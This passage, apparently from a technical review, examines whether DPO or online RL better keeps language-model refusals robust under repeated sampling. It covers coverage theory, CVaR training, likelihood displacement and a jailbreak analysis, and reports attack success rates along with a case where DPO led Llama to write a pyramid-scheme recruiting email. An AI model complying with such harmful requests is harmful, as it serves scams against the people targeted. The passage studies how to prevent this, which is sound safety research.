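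With limited data, the methods can perform differently even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n labelled pairs, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce the error to roughly k log d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. The task shows that two-stage training can learn more from the same pairs, but it doesn't establish that this usually happens. Whether a reward model could predict harmfulness from so few features is an open question.

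In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, training also failed to reach the exact optimum. They used 10,000 reference samples per prompt to estimate the highest average reward any method could reach at each KL divergence from the reference policy. When they trained Zephyr-7B on a safety task and Pythia-1B on summarization, PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of this limit at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit but needed N near 10,000 at the largest divergences. So in practice both families of methods produce a policy other than π*, and the theory does not establish which one leaves less harm in the tail.

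### Why rare harm barely affects an average

Both comparisons score a policy by average reward and KL divergence. Two policies can have nearly equal scores but very different tails.

In the earlier example with β at 0.1, if a refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores −2, moving from the reference policy to π* raises the KL-penalized objective by about 0.19. A policy that stopped at a ρ of one in a thousand would get more than 99% of that gain. But its ρ would still be over four million times that of π*, and 1,000 samples would contain at least one harmful response about 63% of the time. The objective favors π* over this policy by so little that noise in training or small errors elsewhere could easily outweigh the difference. On-policy training has a further difficulty, because harmful samples become scarce as ρ falls.

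An explicit limit on harm helps only in part. Safe RLHF (2023) trains a separate cost model for harmfulness and maximizes the usual objective subject to a cap on the average cost. Solving this with a penalty of strength λ amounts to replacing the reward r with r − λ · cost, so the optimum has the same form as before with a larger gap Δ. The cap also applies to an average over prompts and responses, so very good scores on some responses can offset bad scores on others, as Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Even if the cost were exactly 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the cap would limit only the average unsafe rate, and a few prompts could still fail often.

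The same weakness appears outside language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studies simulated navigation and locomotion, where a policy can meet its limit on average cost while a small share of episodes far exceeds it. Researchers could control this tail only where the policy could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and high-scoring. A refusal meets both conditions when a request is plainly harmful. On borderline requests, a refusal is safe but unhelpful, so the tail is likely to be harder to control.

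### Training on the worst outcomes

Risk-averse training usually replaces the average reward with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward among the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. If refusals score 0 and harmful answers score −Δ, and we leave out the KL term, the average reward on a prompt is −ρΔ, and CVaR is −ρΔ/α as long as ρ is below α. Setting α to 0.1 therefore gives rare harm ten times its usual weight, a useful but modest increase. Focusing on the worst one in 10,000 responses would require about 10,000 samples per prompt to get even one such response on average.

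Chaudhary and colleagues built CVaR into PPO. Training starts with full batches, so that the policy sees enough good responses, and gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring responses. They tested GPT-2 on completing movie reviews positively and on continuing text without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary PPO. Toxicity on the hardest prompts also fell, though the text became slightly less fluent. But the method picks the worst responses from a batch of different prompts, so it mostly targets difficult prompts. A prompt that nearly always gets a safe response and only rarely a harmful one will seldom be selected.

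*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR separately for each prompt, over responses sampled from the policy, which is closer to what tail-robust refusal needs. It also trains a single policy that takes α as an input, so that a developer can adjust the policy's caution after training. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and a cost model that scored harmlessness. Among policies trained at one fixed α, the choice of α made far more difference in the tail than on average. On the worst 20% of outcomes, the policy trained with α at 0.1 scored 8.48 and the policy trained with α at 0.9 scored 5.57. On the worst 80%, which is close to an ordinary average, they scored 9.14 and 8.74. However, the smallest α used in training was 0.1, far above the rate of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 samples.

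Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the cap on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution: at every percentile, the trained policy should cost less than the reference policy. Developers can weight the percentiles, and one weighting corresponds to CVaR. Using Qwen2.5-3B, they measured the share of safe responses, as judged by the cost model:

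| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| CVaR weighting | 97% |

The CVaR-weighted policy had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost and a lower helpfulness score. The tail again pools all prompts, and training used only two samples per prompt, so the results do not show how often a given request would fail under repeated sampling.

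All three methods need fresh samples from the policy, because the worst outcomes change as it learns. This makes them easier to combine with on-policy reinforcement learning than with DPO on fixed pairs.

### Changing the reference policy

Another approach lowers the reference odds without changing the reward. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) analyze jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get past a model's refusals. They treat a prompt as a harmful concept plus a query that presents it, and assume that an attacker who changes the query can shift the model's response distribution by a limited amount. They prove that a successful query very likely exists unless training has concentrated the distribution strongly on safe responses. They argue that the KL penalty is partly to blame, because it ties the trained policy to a reference policy that can still write harmful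 answers. Dropping the penalty altogether could produce a model that refuses everything.

Their modified objective, E-RLHF, keeps the penalty but, on harmful prompts, replaces π_ref(y|x) with π_ref(y|x_s), where x_s is the same prompt preceded by an instruction to follow ethical standards. The trained policy still sees the original prompt. In the odds formula, this lowers ρ_ref and leaves exp(−Δ/β) unchanged. If the instruction cut the reference policy's ρ from 10% to 1% in the earlier example, then with β at 0.5 the optimum's ρ would fall from about 0.2% to 0.02%, and the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 samples would fall from 87% to about 17%. Harmless prompts keep their original reference, so the change avoids some of the drawbacks of a smaller β.

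Su and colleagues tested the same substitution in the DPO loss. Across 11 kinds of request, from direct questions to automated jailbreaks, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0% on HarmBench, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench prompts. A general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The model became less safe when they also added the instruction to the reference prompt for harmless requests. All of these tests used greedy decoding. Both models had a success rate of 0% on direct AdvBench requests, so the test could not show whether they differ in the rare harmful responses that repeated sampling might produce.

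## What fixed pairs leave undetermined

The DPO loss includes only the two responses in each pair. According to the coverage argument against offline training, fixed pairs therefore do not directly limit the probability of any other response, including harmful ones, while training a model on its own samples provides a check on which responses gain probability.

### One pair and three responses

Xu and colleagues give a minimal example. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy writes y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never writes y₃. The dataset has a single pair, in which the labeler preferred y₁ to y₂. If the trained policy writes y₁ with probability a and y₂ with probability b, the DPO loss is

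L = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

This falls to its minimum of zero whenever b is 0 and a is not. A policy that always writes y₁ reaches this minimum, but so does one that writes y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time. PPO would not converge to the second policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that writes a response the reference policy never writes.

Suppose y₁ is a refusal, y₂ is a harmful answer, and y₃ is a different harmful answer that appears in no pair. The reference policy has a ρ of 50%. DPO can reach zero loss with a ρ of 90%.

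The problem remains when labels are noisy. If labelers prefer the refusal 88% of the time and β is 0.5, the expected loss is lowest when the refusal is about 55 times as likely as y₂. A policy with 98.2% refusals, 1.8% y₂ and no y₃ has that ratio, and so does a policy with 9.82% refusals, 0.18% y₂ and 90% y₃.

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any policy PPO can find by fitting a reward model to the pairs and optimizing against it also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimizers that PPO cannot find. The theorem does not establish which of these policies gradient descent will reach.

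Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference pairs covered only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best policy. The researchers attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty.

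### Two coverage conditions

Song and colleagues point out that this example lets the learned reward be arbitrarily wrong and assumes labels without noise. Their own version drops both assumptions and requires the DPO policy's implied reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), to be accurate on average over responses sampled from the reference policy.

DPO can fail even then. Suppose that the reference policy writes only y₁ and y₂, and that the implied reward is too low by a small amount δ on both. Each probability is then its optimal value multiplied by exp(−δ/β), and the missing probability goes to y₃:

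π(y₃) = 1 − exp(−δ/β)

With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 puts about 9.5% of the probability on y₃, and an error of 0.1 puts 63% there. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite in both cases, so the KL-penalized objective is minus infinity.

Song and colleagues define two conditions that a reference policy might satisfy, assuming that the pairs in the dataset come from that policy. Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that

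π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y

Global coverage requires every policy's probability for a response to be at most C_glo times the reference policy's. This includes a policy that always writes the reference policy's least likely response, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. Coverage within a KL ball requires the same inequality, with a constant C_KL, only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some limit. C_KL is never larger than C_glo.

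If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most of order

C_glo · √ε for DPO, and C_KL · √ε for online RL

The three-response construction shows that DPO has no guarantee when global coverage fails. Online RL needs only the weaker condition because its policy's KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. The reference policy has a KL divergence of zero, and no policy can beat its average reward by more than 2R′, so at any larger divergence the KL penalty would exceed the gain in reward. A finite R′ is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, but DPO's implied reward has no such limit.

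This KL divergence, also called the reverse KL, is an average over the trained policy's responses, so measuring it requires samples from that policy. In Xu and colleagues' example, nine in ten of those samples would be y₃, and the drift would be obvious. The DPO loss compares the trained policy with the reference policy only at y₁ and y₂, so it does not reflect the drift. Samples from the reference policy would not reveal it either, because that policy never produces y₃.

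### HyPO: adding a measured KL penalty to DPO

If the missing KL measurement hurts DPO, adding it should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of fixed pairs. The current policy also generates one response to each prompt in a batch, and the update lowers a reverse KL estimate computed from those responses. HyPO doesn't grade the new responses, so it needs neither a reward model nor a value network.

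They compared it with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia model and GPT-4 as judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also beat DPO on two chat benchmarks with Llama 3 8B, but its win rate on summarization was still below published PPO results. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalize better, a possibility their theory doesn't cover.

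HyPO has a more basic limit for refusals, because its extra KL term pulls the policy back toward a reference policy that may itself give harmful answers. If the reference policy has a ρ of 1% on a prompt, the KL term can stop ρ from rising far above 1%, but only the pairs can push it lower. Song and colleagues ran no safety tests and say that the method may not address toxic output.

### Small probabilities instead of zeros

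The infinite penalties above depend on a reference policy that gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. But without top-p truncation, a real language model gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so every response has a nonzero probability too.

Global coverage then holds, but its constant is too large to be useful. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 200 tokens. The least likely of them has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so C_glo is at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The constant for the KL ball is barely smaller if the ball includes every policy within its KL limit. With R′ at 1 and β at 0.1, that limit is 20, which lets a policy put almost 1% of its probability on a response that the reference policy writes with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still permits enormous probability ratios, and assume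 C_KL is reasonably small.

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives online RL a clearer advantage. If reward scores lie between −1 and 1, the optimal policy cannot multiply any response's probability by more than exp(2/β), which is about 55 when β is 0.5 and about 500 million when β is 0.1. Under either limit, practically impossible text such as gibberish remains practically impossible. But when β is 0.1, the limit does not usefully constrain a harmful answer that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. Such answers matter more than gibberish for refusals that must hold under repeated sampling.

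DPO's loss ignores y₃ unless it appears in a pair, even if the reference policy occasionally generates it. If a dataset has one pair per prompt, with both responses sampled from the reference policy, a kind of harmful answer with a probability of 0.1% would appear in only about one pair in 500.

### Generalization beyond the listed pairs

The three-response example also treats each response's probability as a separate quantity. In a neural network, the same weights produce every response, so an update that lowers the probability of one harmful answer may also lower the probabilities of others.

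Song and colleagues show that shared features can help DPO when the dataset omits the best response. If a policy scores each response by a weighted sum of known features, DPO may make the best response more likely while making every response in the data less likely. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, they trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online RL raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. They then removed the shared features and used 500 independent responses, half of which were covered by the training data. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

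How far refusal training generalizes therefore depends on what harmful answers have in common inside the model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts DPO with an ordinary reward model, which scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole text. DPO's implied reward comes instead from the probabilities of the particular tokens. The paper's analysis of training shows that raising the implied reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

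They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same general preference data. Explicit reward models usually ranked paraphrased and translated responses more accurately, but the implied rewards did as well or better in the new domains of mathematics and code. An earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found that the implied reward was on average 3% less accurate across five settings that differed from the training data, and 7% less accurate at worst.

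Those differences are modest, and neither study tested refusals. But the sensitivity to wording matters for ρ, the total probability of all the ways of writing a harmful answer. If DPO suppresses the wording in the dataset more than its paraphrases, the paraphrases will make up most of the remaining probability, and finding them would take many samples.

### Reward-model error on unseen responses

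The coverage argument favors online RL because a grader scores the responses that the policy samples. In most pipelines, that grader is a reward model trained on the same fixed pairs. A pair comparing y₁ and y₂ doesn't determine the score a reward model gives y₃, just as it doesn't determine the probability DPO gives y₃.

The KL penalty limits the effect of a wrong score. Suppose the reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ almost half the time each and the harmful y₃ once in a million samples, and β is 0.1. If the reward model gives y₃ the same score as the refusal y₁ and a much lower score to y₂, the optimal policy produces y₃ about twice in a million samples. If the reward model instead scores y₃ higher than the refusal by 1, the optimal policy produces y₃ about 4% of the time. DPO has no comparable formula for y₃, so a DPO policy could produce it more or less often than in either case.

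A reward model may also become less reliable as training proceeds. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained a model to judge pairs of responses and tracked its accuracy on responses from an online run. Its accuracy fell during the run as the policy moved away from the responses the judge had trained on, though the judge still ranked the pairs more accurately than the trained policies' probabilities did.

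Rare harm is a particular worry because a new kind of harmful answer is by definition unlike most of the training pairs. An online learner may sample such an answer, get a favorable score from the grader and make the answer more likely. Sampling lets the grader score the answer, but training corrects it only if the score is accurate.

### Offline training on the online run's own data

Tang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether coverage explains the gap between online and offline training. They used four tasks: summarization, general chat from Chatbot Arena, and helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic's published data. In place of human judgment, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel the original pairs and later to evaluate the results. The policies and the separate judge that guided online training each had 770 million parameters.

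The online and offline versions both used the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Like DPO, IPO compares a preferred and a rejected response, but it trains toward a fixed gap between their log-ratios instead of rewarding ever larger gaps. The online version sampled both responses from the current policy, and the offline version took them from the dataset. This shared setup avoids the differences in loss and value function that complicate a comparison of PPO with DPO.

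More training moves a policy further from the reference policy, so Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from it. On every task, performance first rose with KL divergence and then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in their training signal. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. The gap between the peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. If anything, the comparison favored the offline method, because Tang and colleagues searched over its settings but used a single configuration for online training.

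They then recorded every prompt, response pair and label from the online runs and used them as an offline dataset. Training on this data in the original order reproduces the online run, because it makes the same updates in the same sequence. Next they shuffled the data, which changed the order but kept the coverage the same.

Offline training on the shuffled data did little better overall than offline training on the original dataset, although it should have matched online training if coverage explained the gap. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance fell markedly as the data was mixed more thoroughly. Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone does not explain the gap, and that it matters whether a response comes from the policy as it is at the time of the update.

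Their results include several exceptions:

- On the general chat task, training on the shuffled data came much closer to online performance.
- When they replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the better of two responses, shuffled data matched online training quite well.
- With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap for ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly.

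Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference for some losses and for larger models, and today's leading models are far larger than any in this experiment.

The shuffled-data test is also limited because it keeps only the recorded responses the same, while coverage depends on the policy as well as the data. A policy trained on shuffled data may shift probability to responses that the online policy never wrote, and no recorded pair would correct that. In an online run, a response that gains much probability soon appears among the new samples. The test is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a sufficiently varied dataset is enough, but weaker evidence against the concern that an offline policy drifts toward responses its data doesn't cover.

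Other datasets in the same study fit this reading. Tang and colleagues built one from pairs of high-quality responses that the final online policy had written, but offline training on them improved the starting policy only slightly. Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting policy worked much better, probably because they included responses that policy was likely to write. Increasing the difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

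None of these results measures ρ. A win rate on harmlessness data is an average over 2,048 prompts, and it can rise because refusals become more polite or informative. The gap in peak performance is smaller on harmlessness, so the large gains on summarization may not carry over to refusals. The size of that gap doesn't show whether the two methods differ in rare harmful completions.

### What later work has added

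*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to question the coverage explanation. If the reward model learns only from the fixed pairs, the new samples it labels add no information about what people prefer. The paper proves that online and offline training have the same optimal policies, regardless of coverage, when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and optimization is exact.

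In practice the gap remained when Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline DPO on summarization with Pythia models, using the same loss, starting model and number of updates for both. For the online version, the policy generated 25 responses per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO. It also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, with no new human labels. Nearly tripling the data with more prompts made almost no difference.

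Swamy and colleagues doubt that better control of the KL divergence is the whole explanation, because both versions used the same regularizer. They propose that judging a response is often simpler than writing a good one, so a reward model is easier to learn from limited pairs and then narrows the search for a policy. Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They found that a model can learn to judge responses through its own probabilities without learning to generate correct ones. They trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph exactly once and return to the start. The trained model could not write a single correct cycle, but its implied reward distinguished correct from incorrect cycles with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than an explicit reward model.

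If Swamy and colleagues are right that on-policy RL helps because responses are easier to judge than to write, it may help less with refusals than with summarization, since a short refusal is easy to write. It could help more on borderline requests, where a good response has to separate safe help from harmful detail.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, also use coverage as the explanation, but let it change during training. In their analysis, a sufficiently large first batch moves the policy closer to the optimum. The improved policy then generates responses that are more informative about the optimum, so the next batch is more useful than the first. Offline training keeps using the starting policy's responses, so its data does not improve in this way.

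They prove the result for policies with known features and a labeler that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the optimum, R bound the distance between the two policies' parameters, and e be the error to reach. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of labelled pairs is

at least C / e² for offline learning in the worst case, and the larger of R² / e² and C · log(R / e) for on-policy DPO

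With C = 20,000, R = 10 and e = 0.01, that is about 200 million pairs offline and one million on-policy. The offline figure is for the hardest case, so the difference may be smaller on real datasets.

Their experimental results are consistent with this. They trained Llama 3 8B on general chat data and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, but did not test safety. Three passes of offline DPO raised the score from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three rounds of on-policy DPO gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, so on-policy DPO did better only after the policy had begun to learn from its improved responses.

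Both kinds of learner still need about C samples before they make reliable progress. If the starting policy almost never writes a response that would reveal the right behavior, the first on-policy batch is no more likely to contain one than an offline dataset from the same policy. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference optimization as mainly reshaping what a model already does and "constrained by what the learner actually produces".

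Kim and colleagues also propose avoiding this limit by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses chosen to be as informative as possible about every feature. In theory, two rounds are enough, and the number of samples needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the optimum. Computing the ideal set requires known features and a separate calculation for each prompt, which would be hard with a large language model. A cruder version for refusal training would mix the model's own samples with collected examples of harmful answers it rarely writes.

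## Where DPO moves the probability it removes

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Training widens this gap, but both log-probabilities can fall in the process. Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, any probability the pair loses goes to other responses.

Suppose a model gives one refusal 60% of the time, a second refusal 30% of the time and harmful answers 10% of the time, and the labeler prefers the first refusal to the second. If training changes these probabilities to 20%, 1% and 79%, the odds of the first refusal over the second rise from 2 to 20. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, while the probability of a harmful answer, ρ, rises from 10% to 79%.

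*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) showed that ordinary training can produce the outcomes that the loss permits in the earlier three-response example. The paper defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

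### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, long responses or the interaction of many training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it would make a certain statement. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO.

After initial fine-tuning, training OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" at one point reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01. "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a space in front. Without the initial fine-tuning, DPO moved OLMo-1B's probability only to harmless variants of "No", but it still moved some of Gemma 2B's to "Yes".

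The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has its own vector W_z, the unembedding, and its logit is the inner product W_z · h. DPO on a one-token pair pushes h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token in proportion to

W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻)

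If the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what they share cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may favor a token with the opposite meaning. In the invented example below, the first coordinate stands for disagreement and the second for plainness, and training moves h by W⁺ − W⁻ = (−1, 1):

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
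| No (preferred) | (1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 0) | −2 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46% |

Real embeddings have a similar geometry. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma 2B, Razin and colleagues found that the part of W⁺ − W⁻ along the vector for "No" had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part had length 3.14. They also proved that the preferred token cannot lose probability in this one-token setting if h stays fixed.

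### The CHES score

In longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at each position. Let S(y) be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of y. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of a pair as

CHES = S(y⁺) · S(y⁻) − ‖S(y⁺)‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts more displacement. The formula simplifies the paper's theorem by giving every pair of positions the same positive weight, although only about 69% of the true weights were positive in the paper's measurements.

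The CHES score still predicted displacement well. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from five levels of the CHES ranking. On general preference data, sets with higher scores consistently produced larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, and the lowest-scoring sets produced a rise. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict displacement. Because longer rejected responses tend to get higher CHES scores, the researchers replaced the score's sums with averages when they used it to filter refusal data.

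### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two moderately safe models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT, refuse more often. They used 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, 85% for training and the rest for testing. Each model generated two responses per request at temperature 1, without top-p truncation. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a general-purpose reward model ranked them. The researchers then trained the models with DPO for one pass through the data, with β set to 0.1.

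On the training requests, the refusal rate at temperature 0.7 fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. The drops on the test requests were similar. In both of its original responses to one request, Llama refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training, it wrote the email.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the preference didn't indicate whether to refuse. Two of Gemma's refusals, for example, both began "I cannot provide". Identical opening words add the same amount to both responses' log-probabilities and cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so the loss does nothing to keep that opening likely. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, but so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

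These are average refusal rates, and not every non-refusal is harmful. But much smaller displacements would matter under repeated sampling. Llama's refusal rate fell by 41 percentage points. This test could not detect a fall one thousandth as large, yet if that fall were spread evenly over the prompts, it alone would give about a one-in-three chance of at least one non-refusal in 1,000 samples.

### What the remedies changed

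Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The second was to add a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability. The third was to replace the models' own pairs with human-labelled pairs of responses from a diverse set of models, always one refusal and one non-refusal.

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
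|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| With a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Human-labelled pairs from diverse models | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of own pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with the supervised term |

Filtering improved refusals even though the preferred responses still became much less likely. A fall of 27.7 in log-probability divides a response's probability by about a trillion, but the lost probability can move to other refusals. The log-probability of preferred responses is therefore a poor measure of safety. The effect on ρ depends on how much of the lost probability goes to harmful answers.

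The filter worked largely by selecting pairs that contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, since these tended to have lower CHES scores. Xu and colleagues also removed pairs with matching safety labels. Filtering by CHES discards most of the data, and keeping 5% of the training set leaves only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

The comparison with human-labelled pairs is less well controlled. Razin and colleagues chose the largest stable learning rate for each dataset, which was five times lower for the human-labelled pairs than for the models' own. Some of the difference in displacement may come from the lower learning rate.

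### Are self-generated pairs the problem?

The training data that reduced refusals came from the model itself, while the external pairs did not reduce them. Sampling from the model is therefore not enough to protect refusals. The risk may grow as a model becomes safer. If ρ is 1% and a developer samples two responses per prompt, only about 2% of pairs contain one harmful and one safe response, and nearly all the others contain two safe ones. An iterative DPO pipeline that picks a preferred response in every pair would train mostly on pairs of safe responses, the kind of data that reduced refusals here.

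Other evidence favors self-generated pairs, provided that the two responses differ enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 10,000 safety prompts but different sources of responses. In the self-generated version, the model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. These are the attack success rates for three of the models on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as judge:

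| Model | Best and worst of own responses | Original human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o response preferred to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 27% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 41% | 66% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, but the ranking depends on the judge. By a simpler keyword measure, pairs from a pool of 11 models did better than self-generated pairs for five of the six models and equally well for the sixth.

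Wang and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4o pairs failed because the model could learn to tell the two writers apart without learning what made a response safe. A simple linear classifier separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Models were safest when trained on pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. Together with the SORRY-Bench result, this suggests that useful pairs differ clearly in safety but not in incidental features like style. Building pairs from the model's own samples reduces style differences, but someone still has to find a harmful sample for each pair.

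### Displacement without more harm

Displacement can also accompany safer behavior. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) fine-tuned base models from eight families on general instructions, then trained them on safety preferences. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, had some of the lowest attack success rates in the comparison. In Gemma 2, where *Suan* tracked likelihoods, both methods also sharply lowered the probability of preferred responses. Both also led to more refusals of harmless requests and lower-quality answers.

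Here the lost probability apparently did not go mainly to harmful responses, though low attack success rates do not rule out a small shift toward them on some prompts. The starting model may explain the difference from the SORRY-Bench experiment. A model without prior safety training gives many harmful answers, so it can improve more just by learning to refuse.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, adds a penalty when the probability of either response in a pair moves away from its reference value. Suan was nearly as safe as DPO and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. The penalty is a drawback under repeated sampling because it also pulls the probability of rejected harmful answers back up toward its reference value.

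Other proposals change the divergence or the optimizer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other functions of the ratio t between the trained and reference probabilities. It proves that avoiding displacement requires a function whose minimum is at t = 1 or above. The KL function, t log t, has its minimum at about t = 0.37, so it fails this condition. The paper does not prove that the condition is sufficient, and its main experiments used one model and one dataset.

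### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a second account of where the probability goes. If training pushes down a rejected token at a single position, and each logit can be adjusted independently, one gradient step of size η lowers the rejected token's logit by η(1 − π(rejected)) and raises every other token's logit by η times that token's probability. Tokens that were already likely therefore gain the most. They call this the squeezing effect and prove that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability.

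Squeezing would tend to make refusals more likely on prompts the model already usually refuses, and less likely on prompts where it usually complies. Suppose the rejected token has a probability of 0.1%, a refusal opening has 90% and a different harmful opening has 9.9%. One large step (η = 5) cuts the harmful opening to 0.2%. If the harmful opening instead starts at 60% and the refusal at 39.9%, the same step raises the harmful opening to 80%. Shared embeddings complicate this pattern. The SORRY-Bench models, for example, refused most requests at first but later refused fewer.

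Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of responses while running DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Preferred responses, rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely, while the total log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that this shift toward the top choices strengthens during training because the rejected response keeps becoming less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the shift to directions in which the loss curves steeply and proposes an optimizer that avoids them.

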